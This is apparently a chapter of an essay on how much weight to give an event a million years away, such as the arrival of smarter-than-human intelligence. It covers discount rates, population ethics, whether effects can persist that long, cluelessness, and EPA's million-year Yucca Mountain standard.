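The discount rate, r, applies to consumption, which includes goods, services and benefits such as clean air. Growth, g, is the yearly percentage rise in average consumption. Eta (η) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra pound does half as much good for someone twice as rich, and if η is 2, it does a quarter as much. Delta (δ) is the rate of pure time preference. Anyone who uses a positive δ gives welfare itself less weight the later it comes, even if the people who receive it are as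 poor as we are and certain to exist.

Small differences in these numbers can change a policy. In 2007 the economist Nicholas Stern set δ at 0.1%, η at 1 and g at 1.3%, which gave a discount rate of 1.4% a year. William Nordhaus used about 5%. At Stern's rate, £1,000 of consumption a century from now is worth about £250 today, and at Nordhaus's less than £8. Stern called for immediate, widespread action on climate change, while Nordhaus preferred to step it up gradually. Greaves traces their disagreement almost entirely to the discount rate.

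Over longer periods, even tiny rates have large effects. The table shows how much of a benefit's value remains.

| Yearly rate | After 100 years | After 10,000 years | After 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 1 part in 10⁴³ | 1 part in 10⁴³²¹ |
| 0.1% | 90% | 1 part in 22,000 | 1 part in 10⁴³⁴ |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 90% | 1 part in 22,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.99% | 99% | 37% |

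If Ann used any constant discount rate that governments apply to roads or hospitals, an event a million years away would count for practically nothing. Whether she should use such a rate depends on the reason for it.

### Future wealth and the chance that nobody is there

The growth term has a sensible basis, because if later people are richer, they need an extra pound less than we do. But growth of 1.3% a year would multiply consumption by 10⁸⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, within about 14,000 years, so growth over a million years must average almost zero. If our descendants settle at a thousand times our consumption and η is 1, an extra pound will do them a thousandth as much good as it does us, whether they live 5,000 or a million years from now.

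The growth term also applies only to extra consumption. A rich person's death is no less bad than a poor person's, so the wealth of future people is no reason to care less if a machine kills them. Greaves notes that the standard framework suits small changes to an existing path of consumption, but the arrival of a smarter species could change the whole path.

Stern accepted the ethical case for a pure time preference rate of zero. He set δ at 0.1% to account for the yearly chance that something other than climate change would wipe people out, because nobody would then be there to benefit. *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* defends discounting for probability in this way, and predicts that it would produce lower rates than people show in practice.

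Parfit (1983), in *Energy policy and the further future*, held that such a discount should depend on an event's probability rather than its date. Two events in the same distant year may have very different chances of happening. If someone's estimate for smarter-than-human intelligence already allows for human extinction, discounting for extinction as well would count that risk twice. Ann left extinction out of her estimate, so she should correct the estimate itself.

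Parfit gave a similar answer to people who justify discounting by the return on investments. Investing money now may be better than preventing a later loss if the money would grow enough to compensate the people who suffer it. But money cannot always make up for ruined health, and no fund could keep growing for a million years.

### Why the rate should fall with time

Many economists think that the discount rate should be lower for more distant benefits. Martin Weitzman argued influentially in 1998 that this follows from our uncertainty about the correct rate. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.001% a year. Weitzman would average the fraction of a benefit's value that remains under each rate, instead of averaging the rates. After a century, 37% remains under the higher rate and 99.9% under the lower one. The average is 68%, which corresponds to a single rate of 0.38% a year.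 After a million years, virtually nothing remains under the higher rate, so the average of 1 part in 44,000 comes almost entirely from the lower one. It corresponds to a single rate of just over 0.001% a year.

Christian Gollier pointed out in 2004 that the discount rate rises with time if we average the future value of an investment instead of the present value of a future benefit. Greaves reports wide agreement that something like Weitzman's conclusion is nevertheless right, though economists still disagree about why.

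If the same method applies to uncertainty about ethics, someone who is 99% sure that the correct discount rate is 1%, and gives a 1% chance to a rate of zero, should give an event at least 1% of its full weight, however distant it is. Some philosophers reject this use of the method. Some of them think people should act on the ethical view they find most likely, and others think moral uncertainty is irrelevant to what people ought to do.

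Governments have adopted discount rates that fall over time, but for much shorter periods. The British Treasury's 2003 guidance lowered the rate to 2% for benefits more than 125 years away and to 1% for the most distant ones. Over a million years, even a 1% rate reduces a benefit's value by a factor of 10⁴³²¹.

A falling discount rate can also make people reverse their plans without learning anything new. Suppose a government always discounts the next 30 years at 4% a year and later years at 1%. In 2026 it prefers a benefit of 130 units in 2326 to one of 100 units in 2306, because discounting over the 20 years between them reduces the larger benefit's relative value by only 18%. By 2300 the benefits are six and 26 years away, so the government applies the 4% rate to both and prefers the earlier one, as officials could have predicted in 2026.

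### The case against pure time preference

Henry Sidgwick, Frank Ramsey and many later writers held that the date of a benefit does not affect its value. Curing someone's headache does as much good in one year as in another, other things being equal. Ramsey called pure time preference, which values a benefit less only because it comes later, "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. Lloyd (2021) defends a form of it in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, but says that almost all other moral philosophers dismiss it.

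The economist Tyler Cowen gave a more precise argument in 1992. Suppose Sarah could live in this century or the next, and that living in the next would be slightly better for her and affect no one else. The later life seems clearly the better outcome. But discounting at 1% a year reduces the weight of a life lived a century later to 37%, so the later life ranks as worse even though it is better for Sarah.

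A constant discount rate also has consequences that are hard to accept. At 1% a year, one death today outweighs the deaths of eight billion people 2,300 years from now. If earlier welfare always counts for more, including in the past, one death 2,000 years ago was as bad as about 440 million today. Economists can avoid the second result by discounting only the future, but people would then predictably regret some of their earlier decisions.

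Those who want a positive δ often reply that a rate of zero demands too much. Kenneth Arrow calculated that, on plausible assumptions, a zero rate would require people to save more than two-thirds of their income for later generations. This objection is stronger than the similar one about giving to the poor, because the people who benefit would mostly be richer than those who make the sacrifice. But a higher η gives less weight to gains for richer people, and so lowers the figure. Cowen and Parfit also answered that future welfare can matter as much as ours without obliging us to maximise the total, so we could openly limit what we owe to later people instead of counting their welfare for less.

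Another worry is that an endless future makes total welfare infinite, so that sums can no longer rank outcomes. Discounting makes the sums finite, but as the economist Partha Dasgupta observed, any positive rate would do this, however small. At a rate of 10⁻¹⁰⁰% a year, an event a million years away would not count for noticeably less than the same event today.

*Choosing the Future* (Millner and Heal, 2021) describes two main approaches to choosing a discount rate, one based on market prices and the other on ethics. Nordhaus took the market approach and accused Stern of imposing his own ethical views on everyone else. People demand interest before they will wait for their money, so a democratic government should perhaps discount as they do. But this evidence is mostly about how people treat their own futures. In *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible* (Marginal Revolution,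 2019), Cowen grants that a person's impatience may count simply because it is that person's preference. Between generations, though, one person is impatient and another has to wait. The economist Arthur Pigou thought governments should act as trustees for the unborn, who can neither vote nor lend.

### Partiality towards people near us in time

Most of us think that parents may care more about their own children than about strangers, without believing that strangers matter less. Mogensen (2022), in *The only ethical argument for positive δ?*, applies this idea to generations. Under what he calls discounting for kinship, we may give extra weight to our children, a little less to our grandchildren, and so on as the relationship becomes more distant.

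Parfit had already considered discounting for kinship. He argued that the extra weight we give our descendants can shrink to nothing, but that we should never care less about them than about strangers alive today. A constant discount rate eventually violates this limit. At 1.5% a year, a person 500 years from now has 1/1,710 of the weight of a person today, so using that rate for kinship while keeping to Parfit's limit would mean valuing one of our own above 1,710 living strangers. Mogensen calls this an excessive degree of clan loyalty and suggests that the weight should never fall below about 1/500.

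Mogensen argues that the limit still applies when humanity acts as a whole, as it might on climate change or AI, even though nobody alive is then a stranger. He reasons that we might have discovered humans on other planets, and that their absence is only an accident, which should not change how we treat our descendants.

Discounting by kinship also produces a falling discount rate, because kinship fades quickly at first and then levels off, so later generations will predictably reverse earlier policies. This doesn't trouble Mogensen, because successive generations are different people with different loyalties, and their reversals need not be irrational in the way a single person's might be.

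Lloyd argues that closeness in time strengthens our duties by itself, even between strangers. He imagines someone trapped in a bunker with two missiles who can disarm only one. The first will kill 5,000 people in five days, and the second will kill 6,000 in seventy years. Many people he asked would save the 5,000. Discounting later deaths by 0.26% a year is enough to justify this choice.

The bunker case may not show that we care less about later people. Over seventy years someone might evacuate the second town, and it is hard to ignore that possibility even if the story rules it out. The economist Shane Frederick's 2003 survey has a similar problem. In one question, the median respondent thought saving 324 lives in a century was as good as saving 100 this year, a discount of about 1.2% a year. But in another, 64% called a death from pollution next year and one in a hundred years equally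 bad. Frederick suspected that some people doubted the distant lives would be saved, and that being asked for a comparison suggested to them that distant lives should count for less.

Lloyd also gives a reason why closeness in time might matter. A person can affect only some future places and times, and people who live at nearly the same time can affect nearly the same ones. He compares this overlap to friendship or nationality, which many philosophers think create special duties. Mogensen thinks the shared experience of living through the same period of history creates only a very weak bond. I find it hard to see why Lloyd's overlap would create a much stronger one.

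Lloyd agrees that the discount must level off above zero, because we have some duty to save anyone at all. If either of them is right, an event a million years away deserves less weight than one next year, but hardly less than one several thousand years away. With Mogensen's minimum of 1/500, a disaster striking ten billion people in the distant future would count as much as one striking 20 million people today.

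### If only effects on particular people matter

On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody, so humanity's destruction would be bad for the people it killed but not for the generations who would never exist. The New York Review of Books recounts that Toby Ord, when he was younger, sometimes took comfort in the thought that humanity's destruction might not be bad, because people who never exist cannot suffer from it.

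These views have a problem even when there will be people in the future. Each of us grew from one egg and one sperm, so if our parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. A large policy affects whom people meet and when they have children. After a few centuries, perhaps nobody alive would have existed if we had chosen a different policy. Parfit called this puzzle the non-identity problem.

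Suppose that our generation chooses between two ways of doing AI research, and only the first leads to a machine that kills everyone a million years from now. If we choose the first, the people the machine kills would never have been born had we chosen the second. As long as their lives were worth living until the machine killed them, our choice was no worse for them than the alternative. On a strict person-affecting view, our choice therefore has no victims, although the killings are bad for the people who die, and anyone alive at the time would have strong reason to stop them.

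In practice, this works like a steep discount. The philosopher Duncan Purves has defended discounting some of a policy's costs on this basis, because the further ahead we look, the more likely it is that the people affected owe their existence to the policy. The discount doesn't apply to lives so bad that they are not worth living. If a machine would keep people in constant misery, then even on a strict view, creating those people is bad for them.

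Many people alive today could see a smarter-than-human intelligence if Ben is right about the next hundred years, so that possibility still counts fully on this view. We might also violate the rights of people who would not exist without our actions. Someone who buries a bomb that kills a child 200 years later has wronged that child, even if burying it also led, by some chain of accidents, to the child's birth.

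The living also care about what happens after their deaths. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks us to imagine learning that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after we die peacefully in old age. He thinks much of what we do, such as cancer research, would then seem pointless. This gives us a personal stake in the next few generations, but it probably doesn't extend to a million years, since few people lose interest in their work when they learn that the Sun will eventually burn out.

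Parfit thought the non-identity problem showed that strict person-affecting views are inadequate. He held that if the same number of people will live whichever policy we choose, it is worse if those who live are worse off than the people who would have lived instead. By this principle, the first research policy is the worse choice, even though no particular person can complain of it. The principle does not cover cases where the numbers differ, such as extinction, so judging how bad it would be if nobody came after us requires a further theory of the value of additional lives.

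### Would being succeeded be a loss?

*Homo sapiens* will probably not last several million years in its present form, since the average mammal species lasts about two million. Émile Torres, a philosopher who writes about human extinction, distinguishes in Salon (2023) between several ways it could end. Extinction is terminal if our species disappears forever, final if we also leave no successors, and normative if our successors lack something they ought to have. According to Torres, many enthusiasts for advanced technology object only to the final and normative kinds. *They might turn me into a luddite at this rate* (2023), a blog post that quotes this account, expresses doubt that the "we" whose future these enthusiasts want to secure includes the blogger's own family.

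Our species could disappear without anybody dying early if our descendants changed slowly over a million years. Every child would belong to the same species as its parents, and no generation would see humanity end. A commenter in the forum discussion *Unpicking extinction* accepts that a biologist might call this extinction but sees nothing bad in it, because we already alter our bodies with transplants and implants.

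Displacement by a machine could be very different, because it might kill people who wanted to live and use the Earth for some purpose that none of them would value. Whether it would be a loss in other respects depends on which things we want to survive.

| What happens | If our species matters | If our values matter | If welfare of any kind matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Our descendants slowly become smarter and keep our values | A loss, though a gradual one | No loss | A gain if they live better |
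| Machines that share our values replace us peacefully | A loss | Little or no loss | A gain if they are conscious and live better |
| Conscious machines with none of our values kill us and live well | A loss | A loss | The deaths are a loss, but the machines' lives might outweigh it |
| Machines that feel nothing kill us | A loss | A loss | A loss |

One reason to value our species itself is loyalty. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that people can take humanity's side without justifying it from the point of view of the universe, and that doing so is unlike racism. Loyalty is a good reason to resist being killed or conquered, but a weaker reason to object to slow change, because loyalty to our children doesn't require that their distant descendants resemble us.

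People who care most about values can welcome non-human successors. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book warns against building superintelligent machines, are sometimes asked whether a smarter species ought to replace us. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, from If Anyone Builds It, they answer that they do care about beings other than humans, but expect such machines to fail to fulfil those values. They therefore object to being replaced by such machines. *What do we do about the Inevitable?*, a short forum post, similarly recommends trying to make sure that our successor is a decent one, since every species ends eventually.

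But our descendants might not keep our values either. Many people a thousand years ago accepted slavery and would have been appalled by our views on religion. Over 100,000 generations, values could change so much that our descendants would seem as strange to us as a machine would. Hanson has argued that much of the fear of AI is a fear of this kind of change. Still, parents and teachers would shape each generation of our descendants, who would probably continue to feel pain and love their children, while a machine might do neither.

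If only welfare matters, it makes no difference who has it. Longtermism is a movement that gives priority to protecting humanity's long-term future. A critical account in Public Seminar (2026) describes its ideal as a future in which vast numbers of our digital descendants live for billions of years across the galaxies. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* claims that some powerful people in Silicon Valley go further and would be pleased if machines replaced us within two decades. The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* objects that writers who look forward to life without bodies are confused about what makes a human life good.

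Concern for welfare does not by itself justify letting machines kill us. Most people think it is wrong to kill someone to make room for a happier person, and killing eight billion people for that reason is no better. It also matters whether the machines would have any welfare, since a machine could outperform us without being conscious. If such machines replaced us, they might do brilliant science for millions of years with no one there to enjoy it.

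## Whether people alive now can influence an event that far off

Caring about people a million years from now gives us a reason to act only if we can still affect them and can tell whether the effect will be good or bad. Aaronson doubted both when he questioned early preparation in the comments under *The Singularity Is Far*. The effects of preparing might fade before the event, or they might last and do good or harm that nobody can foresee.

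### How fast effects fade

If half of what an action achieves disappeared every 1,000 years, about 1 part in 10³⁰¹ would remain after a million years, or 1,000 halvings. Most projects have a much shorter half-life. For example, Zachary Elkins and colleagues estimated in 2009 that national constitutions last about 19 years on average.

Ann, who thinks a smarter-than-human intelligence has a one-in-a-million chance of arriving each year, has slightly more influence than this suggests. The last column of the table shows the average share of an effect that will remain when the intelligence arrives, if she is right.

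| Half-life of the effect | Left after 1 million years | Average share left when Ann's event arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1 part in 10³⁰¹⁰ | 0.014% |
| 1,000 years | 1 part in 10³⁰¹ | 0.14% |
| 10,000 years | 1 part in 10³⁰ | 1.4% |
| 100,000 years | 1 part in 1,024 | 13% |
| 1 million years | 50% | 59% |

The two columns differ because Ann sees a small chance that the event happens early, when the effect is still strong. With a half-life of 1,000 years, 99% of her expected influence comes from the chance that it happens within the next 7,000 years. If the event is a million years away, she has practically no influence on it.

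Not everything fades at a steady rate, however. Tarsney (2023), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, imagines a society whose values drift at random and are as likely to get better as worse in any period. If we improve them by one step today, their expected position will be one step higher in every later period. After a million steps, random drift will typically have moved them about 1,000 steps up or down, so our one step raises the chance that they end up better than they are now by only about 1 in 2,500. That is small, but far larger than 1 in 10³⁰¹. If something such as human nature keeps pulling values back to where they started, the improvement will instead shrink exponentially.

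An effect can also last if something keeps repairing it. Peas and cows have been evolving separately for more than a billion years, but their versions of a protein called histone H4 differ in only two of 102 places, because natural selection kept removing mutations that altered the gene. To influence an event a million years away, we would need to start something that maintains itself similarly, or make a physical change that nothing will reverse.

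An effect can also last without mattering to anyone. Tarsney gives the example of burying an object that doesn't corrode. It will probably still be there in a million years, and would not be there if nobody had buried it.

### Events that cancel what we achieve

Tarsney divides the value of a lasting change into four factors: whether the new state is better than the old one, whether our efforts make it more likely, whether it persists, and whether the old state would have persisted without us. People often forget the last factor. Newton and Leibniz independently invented calculus within about a decade of each other, so if either had died young, we would know roughly as much mathematics today.

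Tarsney then compares two ways of spending $1 million. A public health programme in poor countries would save about 333 lives, or 10,000 years of healthy life. The alternative is research that slightly raises the chance that civilisation still exists in 1,000 years. He assumes that humanity could raise this chance by one percentage point if everyone worked on nothing else for those 1,000 years. A million dollars would pay ten people for a year, or two trillionths of that total labour, and so would raise the chance by 2 in 10¹⁴. He considers this figure much too pessimistic, and chose it to make the research as hard as possible to justify.

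After the first 1,000 years, an event might cancel whatever the research achieved, so that it no longer mattered whether we had survived that period. Civilisation might be destroyed anyway, or, if it had already died out, another intelligent species might evolve or arrive from space and take its place. Let r be the yearly rate of such events.

Suppose first that humanity stays on Earth and enjoys six billion years of healthy life each year. Multiplying by 2 in 10¹⁴ gives an expected benefit of 0.00012 healthy years for every year until a cancelling event. The research would match the health programme's 10,000 healthy years only if the average wait for such an event were at least about 83 million years, which means r could be no higher than about 1 in 83 million. Even if humanity faced only the average mammal's extinction rate of 1 in 2 million a year, the research would be worth about 240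 healthy years, or 2.4% as much as the health programme.

The result changes if people settle other stars. Tarsney assumes that they start in 1,000 years, spread in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light, and settle an average of 300 million people per star. The volume they occupy then grows with the cube of the time since they started, and so, roughly, does the number of stars in it. Under these assumptions, the research beats the health programme if r is below about 1 in 7,400.

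| Yearly chance of a cancelling event | Value of the research if humanity stays on Earth | Value if it settles other stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.0003 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.012 | 47 million |

(A value of 1 means that the research does as much good as the health programme.)

Under less pessimistic assumptions, r could be higher even for a civilisation that never leaves the Earth. If $1 million bought a one-in-ten-billion reduction in risk, and the future population enjoyed a hundred times as much welfare as today's, r could be as high as 0.6% a year.

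Nobody knows which row of the table is right, and Tarsney argues that this uncertainty favours the research. Someone who thinks there is only a one-in-a-thousand chance that people will settle the stars, and then a one-in-a-thousand chance that r is as low as 1 in a million, should still value the research 47 times as highly as the health programme. But almost all of that value comes from the one-in-a-million chance that both are true, multiplied by the 2 in 10¹⁴ chance that the money makes any difference. Tarsney calls it fanaticism to let such tiny probabilities decide what we do, and is unsure whether it is a mistake. His calculation also counts extra people as a benefit, which a strict person-affecting view does not.

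Tarsney's results fit a window of a few million years rather well. If the chance that some later event cancels the research's effect is 1 in 100,000 each year, and humanity settles the stars, about 99% of the research's value arises within the first million years. Tarsney concludes that people who give priority to the far future should perhaps think in thousands or millions of years, not billions.

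### What might last

Preventing extinction is the most promising way to influence an event that far off, because extinction is so hard to reverse and would leave no descendants to build, become or meet a smarter-than-human intelligence. But preventing it this century would not protect humanity in later ones. If we saved humanity today, it would have a 61% chance of lasting another million years at the mammal extinction rate. At 1 in 1,300 a year, Ord's estimate without AI, the chance would be about 1 in 10³³⁴. So saving humanity now affects an event a million years away only if the risk later falls a great deal.

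Tarsney doubts that settlements in space would be enough to bring about that fall in risk. They would protect us from asteroids and supervolcanoes, which are a small part of the danger, but it is much less clear that they would protect us from engineered diseases or hostile machines. He also points out that people a century ago could hardly have imagined most of the risks that worry us today.

Institutions and values have a much worse record. The Catholic Church is among the oldest large institutions, and a million years is about 500 times its age. If an institution had a 1 in 2,000 chance of ending each year, its chance of surviving a million years would be about 1 in 10²¹⁷. Surviving in name would not be enough, since a church or a state can keep its name for centuries while its members change their minds about slavery, war and money.

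Some arrangements might become fixed, however. A society can have several stable states, just as a country can drive on the left or the right, and small pushes have the most effect before it settles into one. A world government or machine enforcement might make a ban on smarter minds last, and could do the same for other laws and values. Tarsney thinks changes to institutions or values are generally easier to undo than extinction, and easier for later people to make if we fail to. He therefore expects cancelling events to be more frequent for such changes than for extinction.

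A smarter-than-human intelligence could be one of these events. If it had the power to replace every law and custom, whatever we had established would last only until it arrived, unless its makers had given it our values. If it kept the values they gave it indefinitely, its makers would have far more influence than anyone before them. People living a million years earlier would have to influence those makers through 30,000 or more generations, which would be difficult.

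Knowledge is easier to pass on, because people can copy it. Suppose a single archive holds a text and has a 1% chance of losing it each century. The text has about 2 chances in 10⁴⁴ of surviving 10,000 centuries, or a million years. Now suppose ten archives hold copies, each with a 10% chance of losing its copy in any century, and the remaining archives always replace lost copies. The text disappears only if all ten lose it in the same century, which has a one in ten billion chance of happening in any given century. Over a million years, the chance of losing the text is about one in a million.

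That calculation assumes the losses are independent, but a collapse of civilisation could destroy every archive or leave nobody able to read them. For about 1,700 years, nobody could read cuneiform, the script of ancient Mesopotamia. Scholars deciphered it in the nineteenth century because clay tablets survive neglect and because they could draw on other languages they knew.

Even if a text survives, engineers about to build a smarter-than-human machine would know far more about the subject than we do, and would probably rediscover anything useful we had written. But they could not rediscover our history, so a record of what people tried, what went wrong and what they wanted for their descendants would be irreplaceable. It might influence a civilisation that had no other account of its origins, if its readers paid attention.

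### When the far future should decide a choice

Greaves and MacAskill (2021) begin *The case for strong longtermism* by saying that we may be early in history. Even if humanity lasts only as long as a typical mammal species, they write, it has more than 200,000 years left. According to Thornley's *Summary* of the paper, they defend a claim about value and a claim about what we should do. The first is that the most important feature of our actions is their effect on the far future. The second follows from the first if we ought to choose the best option when the stakes are high and the sacrifice is modest.

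The argument depends on multiplying a small probability by a very large number of people. Suppose an action reduces the chance of human extinction this century by one in a billion. It would save an average of eight lives among the eight billion people alive now. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, with ten billion births a century, 100 trillion people would be born in that time, and the same action would allow an average of 100,000 more of them to exist.

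This conclusion does not depend on humanity lasting a million years. If the extinction rate were 1 in 1,300 a year, humanity would last another 1,300 years on average, and 130 billion people would be born in that time. The action would then be worth about 130 future lives, still 16 times its benefit to people alive today. The argument for preventing extinction can therefore succeed even if we have no influence on what happens a million years from now, and its success does not show that we have such influence.

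Few choices have this form, though. In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad (2023) examines a strong version of the view, on which an action's long-term benefits outweigh all its short-term effects. He argues that this is true of only a few of our choices, and perhaps of none. Harris's summary of the paper for the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford lists Thorstad's three reasons.

Thorstad's first reason is that effects may diminish rapidly, as in the half-life calculation. The second is that lasting effects may "wash out": we cannot predict whether they will be good or bad, so the possible benefits and harms balance in our estimates. The third is that we may be unaware of our best options. For example, a letter written today might improve the next million years, but nobody knows what it should say or who should receive it.

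Tarsney uses a similar example to show that we lack knowledge, not power. A person who knew the chances of every outcome could write a book of instructions for the world's leaders, and include enough new theorems and correct predictions to persuade them to follow it. They would need no special authority or money. The rest of us could physically write the same book, but we have no way to identify it among all the books we might write.

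Thorstad's reasons apply well to most of what people do. A council choosing which road to repair has no reason to consider the distant future. His reasons are less convincing against tracking asteroids, because astronomers understand the danger, can predict orbits decades ahead, and know that a large enough impact would have permanent effects. One such option is enough to make the far future matter to a donor or government that is free to spend its money on anything. Preparing for an intelligence a million years away is much more like repairing the road, because nobody can name an action and trace its effects that far.

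### Not knowing which way an effect will push

Some of our effects on a distant event will last, and we can partly predict them. For example, if civilization collapsed, the survivors would not have the coal and oil we have burned, which would probably slow any recovery and so delay the arrival of a smarter-than-human intelligence. The delay might be good if the survivors became wiser in the meantime, but not if they lived in misery for another 50,000 years and then built the same machine.

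The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that, for nearly everything we do, the consequences we can foresee are a tiny part of the total, and we are clueless about the rest. He imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, without knowing that Hitler will be among her descendants. Our actions change who is born, as in the non-identity problem, and these effects spread through later generations instead of fading. Lenman took this as an objection to consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an action depends only on its consequences.

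One reply is that such unforeseeable effects need not change our decisions. Suppose that stopping to help an injured stranger saves one life but also changes who is born, with an even chance of saving or losing a million lives later. The later effects average zero, so helping still saves one life on average. We can hardly be confident that things will turn out better if we help, but we have no reason to expect them to turn out worse.

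Greaves accepted this reply in 2016 for cases where the possibilities are symmetrical. The bandit's victim might have been the ancestor of a tyrant or of someone who would have stopped one, and the bandit had no evidence for either. Greaves called this simple cluelessness. She thought the more serious problem was complex cluelessness, where we have evidence of systematic effects in both directions but no good way to weigh it. For example, nets that protect children from malaria also affect population growth, economic development and politics, and there are real arguments on each side about whether those effects are good.

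Preparing for a smarter-than-human intelligence could do both good and harm, in ways that are hard to weigh. A permanent government institute that studies how to make such machines safe might train careful researchers and pass on a tradition of caution. It might also spread techniques that help reckless people build the machine sooner, or turn an early mistake into a doctrine that nobody dares to question. These possible benefits and harms are not symmetrical, so we can't assume that they cancel out.

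Suppose the institute has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the fate of ten billion people, for better or worse, so that 10,000 lives are at stake on average. If its influence had a 50% chance of being good, the expected benefit would be zero. At 51% it would be 200 lives, and at 52% it would be 400. If the same money could save 300 lives through clinics, the choice would depend on whether the right figure is 51% or 52%. If we know only that the figure is between 45% and 55%, the expected benefit could be anywhere from −1,000 to +1,000 lives.

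Some philosophers answer that we should settle on a best guess anyway, because refusing to guess is also a choice with consequences. Tarsney's model relies on exact probabilities of this sort. But the guess may depend only on which argument we heard last, and it would still decide between the institute and the clinics.

Others would keep the whole range and require us to prefer an option only if it is better at every point in that range. Here, the government could choose either option. This rule avoids false precision, but it rules out few choices. Mogensen argued in 2021 that under such a rule we might not even have to prefer a charity that prevents malaria to one that grants wishes to sick children, because their long-run effects are equally unclear.

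People who reject consequentialism have an easier answer, because they can hold that we have duties to rescue people, keep promises and avoid foreseeable harm, whatever happens in a million years. This seems right, and it explains why the clinics are a reasonable choice. It doesn't show how to help the distant future, but it does mean that we need not work that out before doing anything else.

More research might narrow the range, but forecasters have no record of success over such periods. Philip Tetlock found that political experts' accuracy fell to only somewhat better than chance for forecasts about five years ahead. Tarsney knows of no set of forecasts looking more than a century ahead that could be used to measure accuracy at that range. He also quotes the philosopher G. E. Moore, who wrote in 1903 that nobody acting rationally would rely on a forecast beyond "a few centuries at most".

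Cluelessness is a smaller problem for Ben, who sees a 60% chance of such an intelligence arising in the next hundred years. If an unsafe machine would kill people alive today, preventing that would clearly benefit them, even if Ben cannot tell how it would affect the year 1,000,000. He may still be wrong about which policies would prevent it, but he can check them against today's machines and governments. Ann cannot do this for machines that nobody will design for a million years.

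### A rule for the next million years

The United States government has made one policy for a period this long. It concerns Yucca Mountain, a ridge in the Nevada desert, which Congress chose as a burial site for nuclear waste. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, noted in a 2004 ruling that such waste can outlast human civilisation as we know it, and that planners had earlier considered burying it in polar ice or sending it to the Sun.

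In 2001, the Environmental Protection Agency set a standard that applied for 10,000 years. Congress had required it to follow the findings of the National Academy of Sciences, which reported in 1995 that there was no scientific basis for stopping at 10,000 years. The Academy thought the greatest exposure might come only after several hundred thousand years, when the containers had failed and water had carried the waste away. It judged that the rock would stay stable enough to make predictions over about a million years. Nevada and an environmental group sued, and the court struck down the 10,000-year limit because it contradicted these findings.

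EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008) set two limits in its place. For the first 10,000 years, the waste may add no more than 15 millirem a year to the radiation dose of a hypothetical person who lives near the site as local people do now. From then until a million years after burial, the limit rises to 100 millirem a year. For comparison, an average American receives about 300 millirem a year from natural sources. EPA had first proposed 350 for the later period, but most commenters opposed it, many because it seemed unfair to future generations.

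EPA justified the weaker limit by the growing uncertainty of predictions over time, not by a discount on the welfare of later people. It considered a strict numerical test less meaningful after 10,000 years. The Congressional Research Service's *EPA’s Final Health and Safety Standard for Yucca Mountain* describes the rule as the federal government's first attempt to regulate public health so far ahead. At the time, EPA knew of only one other country, Switzerland, with a numerical standard for nuclear waste that covered a million years.

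Engineers have to estimate the effects of earthquakes, volcanoes, a wetter climate and corrosion to show that the repository would meet the standard. They may ignore any event with a chance below 1 in 100 million a year, or about 1% over a million years. They can make these estimates because the mountain consists of volcanic ash more than ten million years old, and because radioactive decay follows a fixed law that political changes don't affect. Half of any amount of plutonium-239 decays in about 24,000 years.

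People are much harder to predict, so the rule excludes most changes in them. According to FindLaw's copy, the rule requires the Department of Energy to assume that society, human biology, knowledge and technology will stay as they were when it applied for a licence. Only the geology, water and climate may change. This is sensible for testing a repository, since nobody could design one for every possible future society. But a smarter-than-human intelligence would be a change in biology or technology, so the same assumption would exclude the event we wanted to prepare for.

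We also know that more radiation in drinking water would be bad for any people like us, and keeping radioactive waste sealed does not depend on our descendants sharing our aims. A new kind of mind would depend on choices made by people who are not yet born, and they could undo our plans or improve on them. Burying the waste deeper reduces the danger even if everyone forgets it is there, whereas advice about building a safe machine is useless unless someone remembers it, understands it and agrees with it.

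The planners did try to send a message. The regulations, as CustomsMobile reposts them, mention surface markers "as permanent as practicable", public archives and government control of the land. EPA issued a standard for the next million years, but within three years the Obama administration had moved to abandon the repository, in 2010, and Congress had stopped funding it.

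## Whether to act now or later when the date is unknown

How much it helps to prepare now for a smarter-than-human intelligence depends on when it arrives. To decide whether to prepare now, a person can multiply the probability of each possible date by the difference that acting now would make if the intelligence arrived then, and add up the results. The average date can be a very poor guide to whether to prepare now.

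Suppose Clare puts 90% of her confidence in the uniform distribution over three million years and 10% in the log-uniform one. Her chance that the event comes within a century is

0.9 × 1/30,000 + 0.1 × 1/6,

or about 1 in 60. Nearly all of it comes from the view that she thinks is probably wrong. Her average date is about 1.4 million years away, and if she planned for that date alone she would do nothing. But few people would board a plane that had a 1 in 60 chance of crashing.

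### When early work is worth its cost

Suppose a government could spend $1 billion on research that would help only if the intelligence arrived within a century. At the cost Tarsney assumes for a health programme, the same money would save about 333,000 lives. If a dangerous machine would threaten eight billion people, and p is the chance that it arrives within the century, the research does as much good as the health programme only if it lowers the chance that the machine kills everyone by

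333,000/(8 billion × p).

| View | Chance of arrival within a century | Reduction in risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ben | 60% | 0.007 percentage points |
| Log-uniform only | 1 in 6 | 0.025 points |
| Clare | 1 in 60 | 0.25 points |
| Ann | 1 in 10,000 | 42 points |
| Uniform only | 1 in 30,000 | Impossible (over 100 points) |

These figures include only the people alive when the machine arrives, not later generations. Clare should fund the research if $1 billion would reduce the danger from, say, 10% to 9.75%. If other people would do nine-tenths of the work anyway, the whole project would have to achieve ten times as much. Ann should choose the health programme. If $1 billion could lower the risk by at most one percentage point, the research would not be worthwhile with less than a 1 in 240 chance of arrival within the century.

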